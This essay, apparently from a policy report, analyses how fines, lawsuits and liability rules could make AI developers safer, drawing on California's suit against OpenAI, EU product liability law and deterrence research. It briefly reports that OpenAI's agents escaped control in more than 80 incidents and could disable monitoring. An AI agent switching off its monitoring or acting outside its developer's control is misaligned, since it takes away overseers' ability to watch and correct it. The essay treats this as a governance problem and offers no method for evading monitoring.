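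California's lawsuit against OpenAI is about AI agents acting on their own, not people misusing them, but it tests whether the state can penalize an AI developer at all. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only about $400,000. But courts can count far more violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing, based on about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

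California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. A company spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit seems to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups seek a court order against five developers, including OpenAI. Florida's lawsuit, filed in June, is closer to misuse because it concerns ChatGPT's dangers to the public. It names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

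Legislators can also weaken the threat of liability by limiting what companies owe. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield AI developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

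The EU, by contrast, is moving away from liability caps. Its old product liability rules let countries cap what a producer owed for deaths and injuries from one defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The new rules, for products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, cover software and have no such cap.

### Do companies respond to inspections and fines?

Evidence from other industries suggests that penalties can make companies safer. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces chosen at random for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs.

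Fining one company can deter others. In a study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. Publicity can also deter violations. Johnson (2020) found that one press release about a workplace's safety violations improved compliance nearby as much as 210 inspections would have.

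Larger fines have a weaker record. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency raised some penalties for hazardous-waste violations nearly tenfold. Sarah Stafford (2002) found that violations fell, but by much less than penalties had risen. A 2016 review of research on corporate crime, led by Natalie Schell-Busey, found that authorities got the best results when they combined measures such as inspections, penalties and education.

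Evidence on street crime shows that police presence matters more than longer sentences. That lesson is easier to apply to companies than to mass killers, because a regulator can check every month whether a known company still runs its filters, while police can't check on an attacker they haven't identified. Punishment for dropping a safeguard could therefore be very likely even if the attack the safeguard prevents is very rare.

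Regulators need enough staff to do this. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That might be enough to watch a dozen large developers, at three people each, but testing a model's safeguards takes more expertise than counting injuries. The campaigners Uuk quotes also complain that the EU's strictest duties depend largely on what developers say about themselves.

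### When someone else commits the crime

A company can argue that the attacker caused the deaths, not it. American courts have sometimes agreed. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the maker of the fertilizer they said was in the bomb. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1998, partly because it thought the company could not have foreseen the bomber's crime.

The law treats foreseeable crimes differently. In 2005 a New York jury gave the Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, 68% of the blame for the 1993 bombing there and the terrorists 32%, because the Port Authority had ignored warnings about its car park. The state's highest court overturned the verdict in 2011, but only because the Port Authority was a public body with legal immunity. An AI developer that has warned the public about biological misuse would find it hard to argue that such misuse was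 unforeseeable.

Under the EU's new product liability rules, a producer's liability isn't reduced because someone else's act contributed to the harm, though victims still have to show that the product was defective. If a regulator fines a company early, for example for switching off its filters, nobody has to decide how much the company was to blame for a murder.

### Models that nobody can recall

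If a company finds that its hosted chatbot is helping attackers, it can improve the filters or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either for copies people have already downloaded. A penalty after release might discourage the next dangerous model but wouldn't remove the first one. Penalties on open-weight developers therefore have to influence the decision to release.

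These developers should arguably be held responsible, since they know that someone will probably remove a model's safeguards. But they receive little of the benefit their models create. Suppose a free model would be worth $1 billion to its users, cause $100 million of harm on average, and earn its developer $20 million. Society would gain from its release, but a developer who had to pay for the harm would keep it private. If the model also had even a 0.1% chance of enabling a $1 trillion disaster, society would lose from its release, because the average harm would rise by $1 billion.

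Current law treats some of these developers leniently. The EU's new product liability rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. SB 53's fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small laboratory could release a dangerous model without risking such a fine.

Penalties may not reach foreign developers at all. A developer with no staff, assets or customers in California can ignore a Californian fine. The EU can threaten to keep a company out of its market, but people there may still download the company's open-weight model from a website elsewhere. Governments would have more influence over the domestic companies that an attacker also needs, such as a cloud provider that rents out computers or a supplier that sells DNA.

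### Would penalties make companies hide their mistakes?

Companies may disclose less if regulators punish them or other developers for what they reveal. According to Boone, California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise.

But getting rid of penalties would not necessarily make companies more open, because they can be secretive even without heavy fines. California says OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents to the public, and accuses it of refusing to give investigators full details.

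A better answer is to punish concealment more than the mistake. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty. Suppose the authorities would discover 30% of the incidents that AI companies hide, and would fine the company $10 million for each. Hiding an incident would then cost $3 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would report it if reporting cost less than that.

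SB 53 caps the fine for failing to report an incident at $1 million, which lowers the expected cost of hiding one to $300,000. A lawsuit over a reported incident could easily cost more. Employees can make concealment riskier by speaking up, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 forbids developers to stop covered staff from disclosing dangers to public safety.
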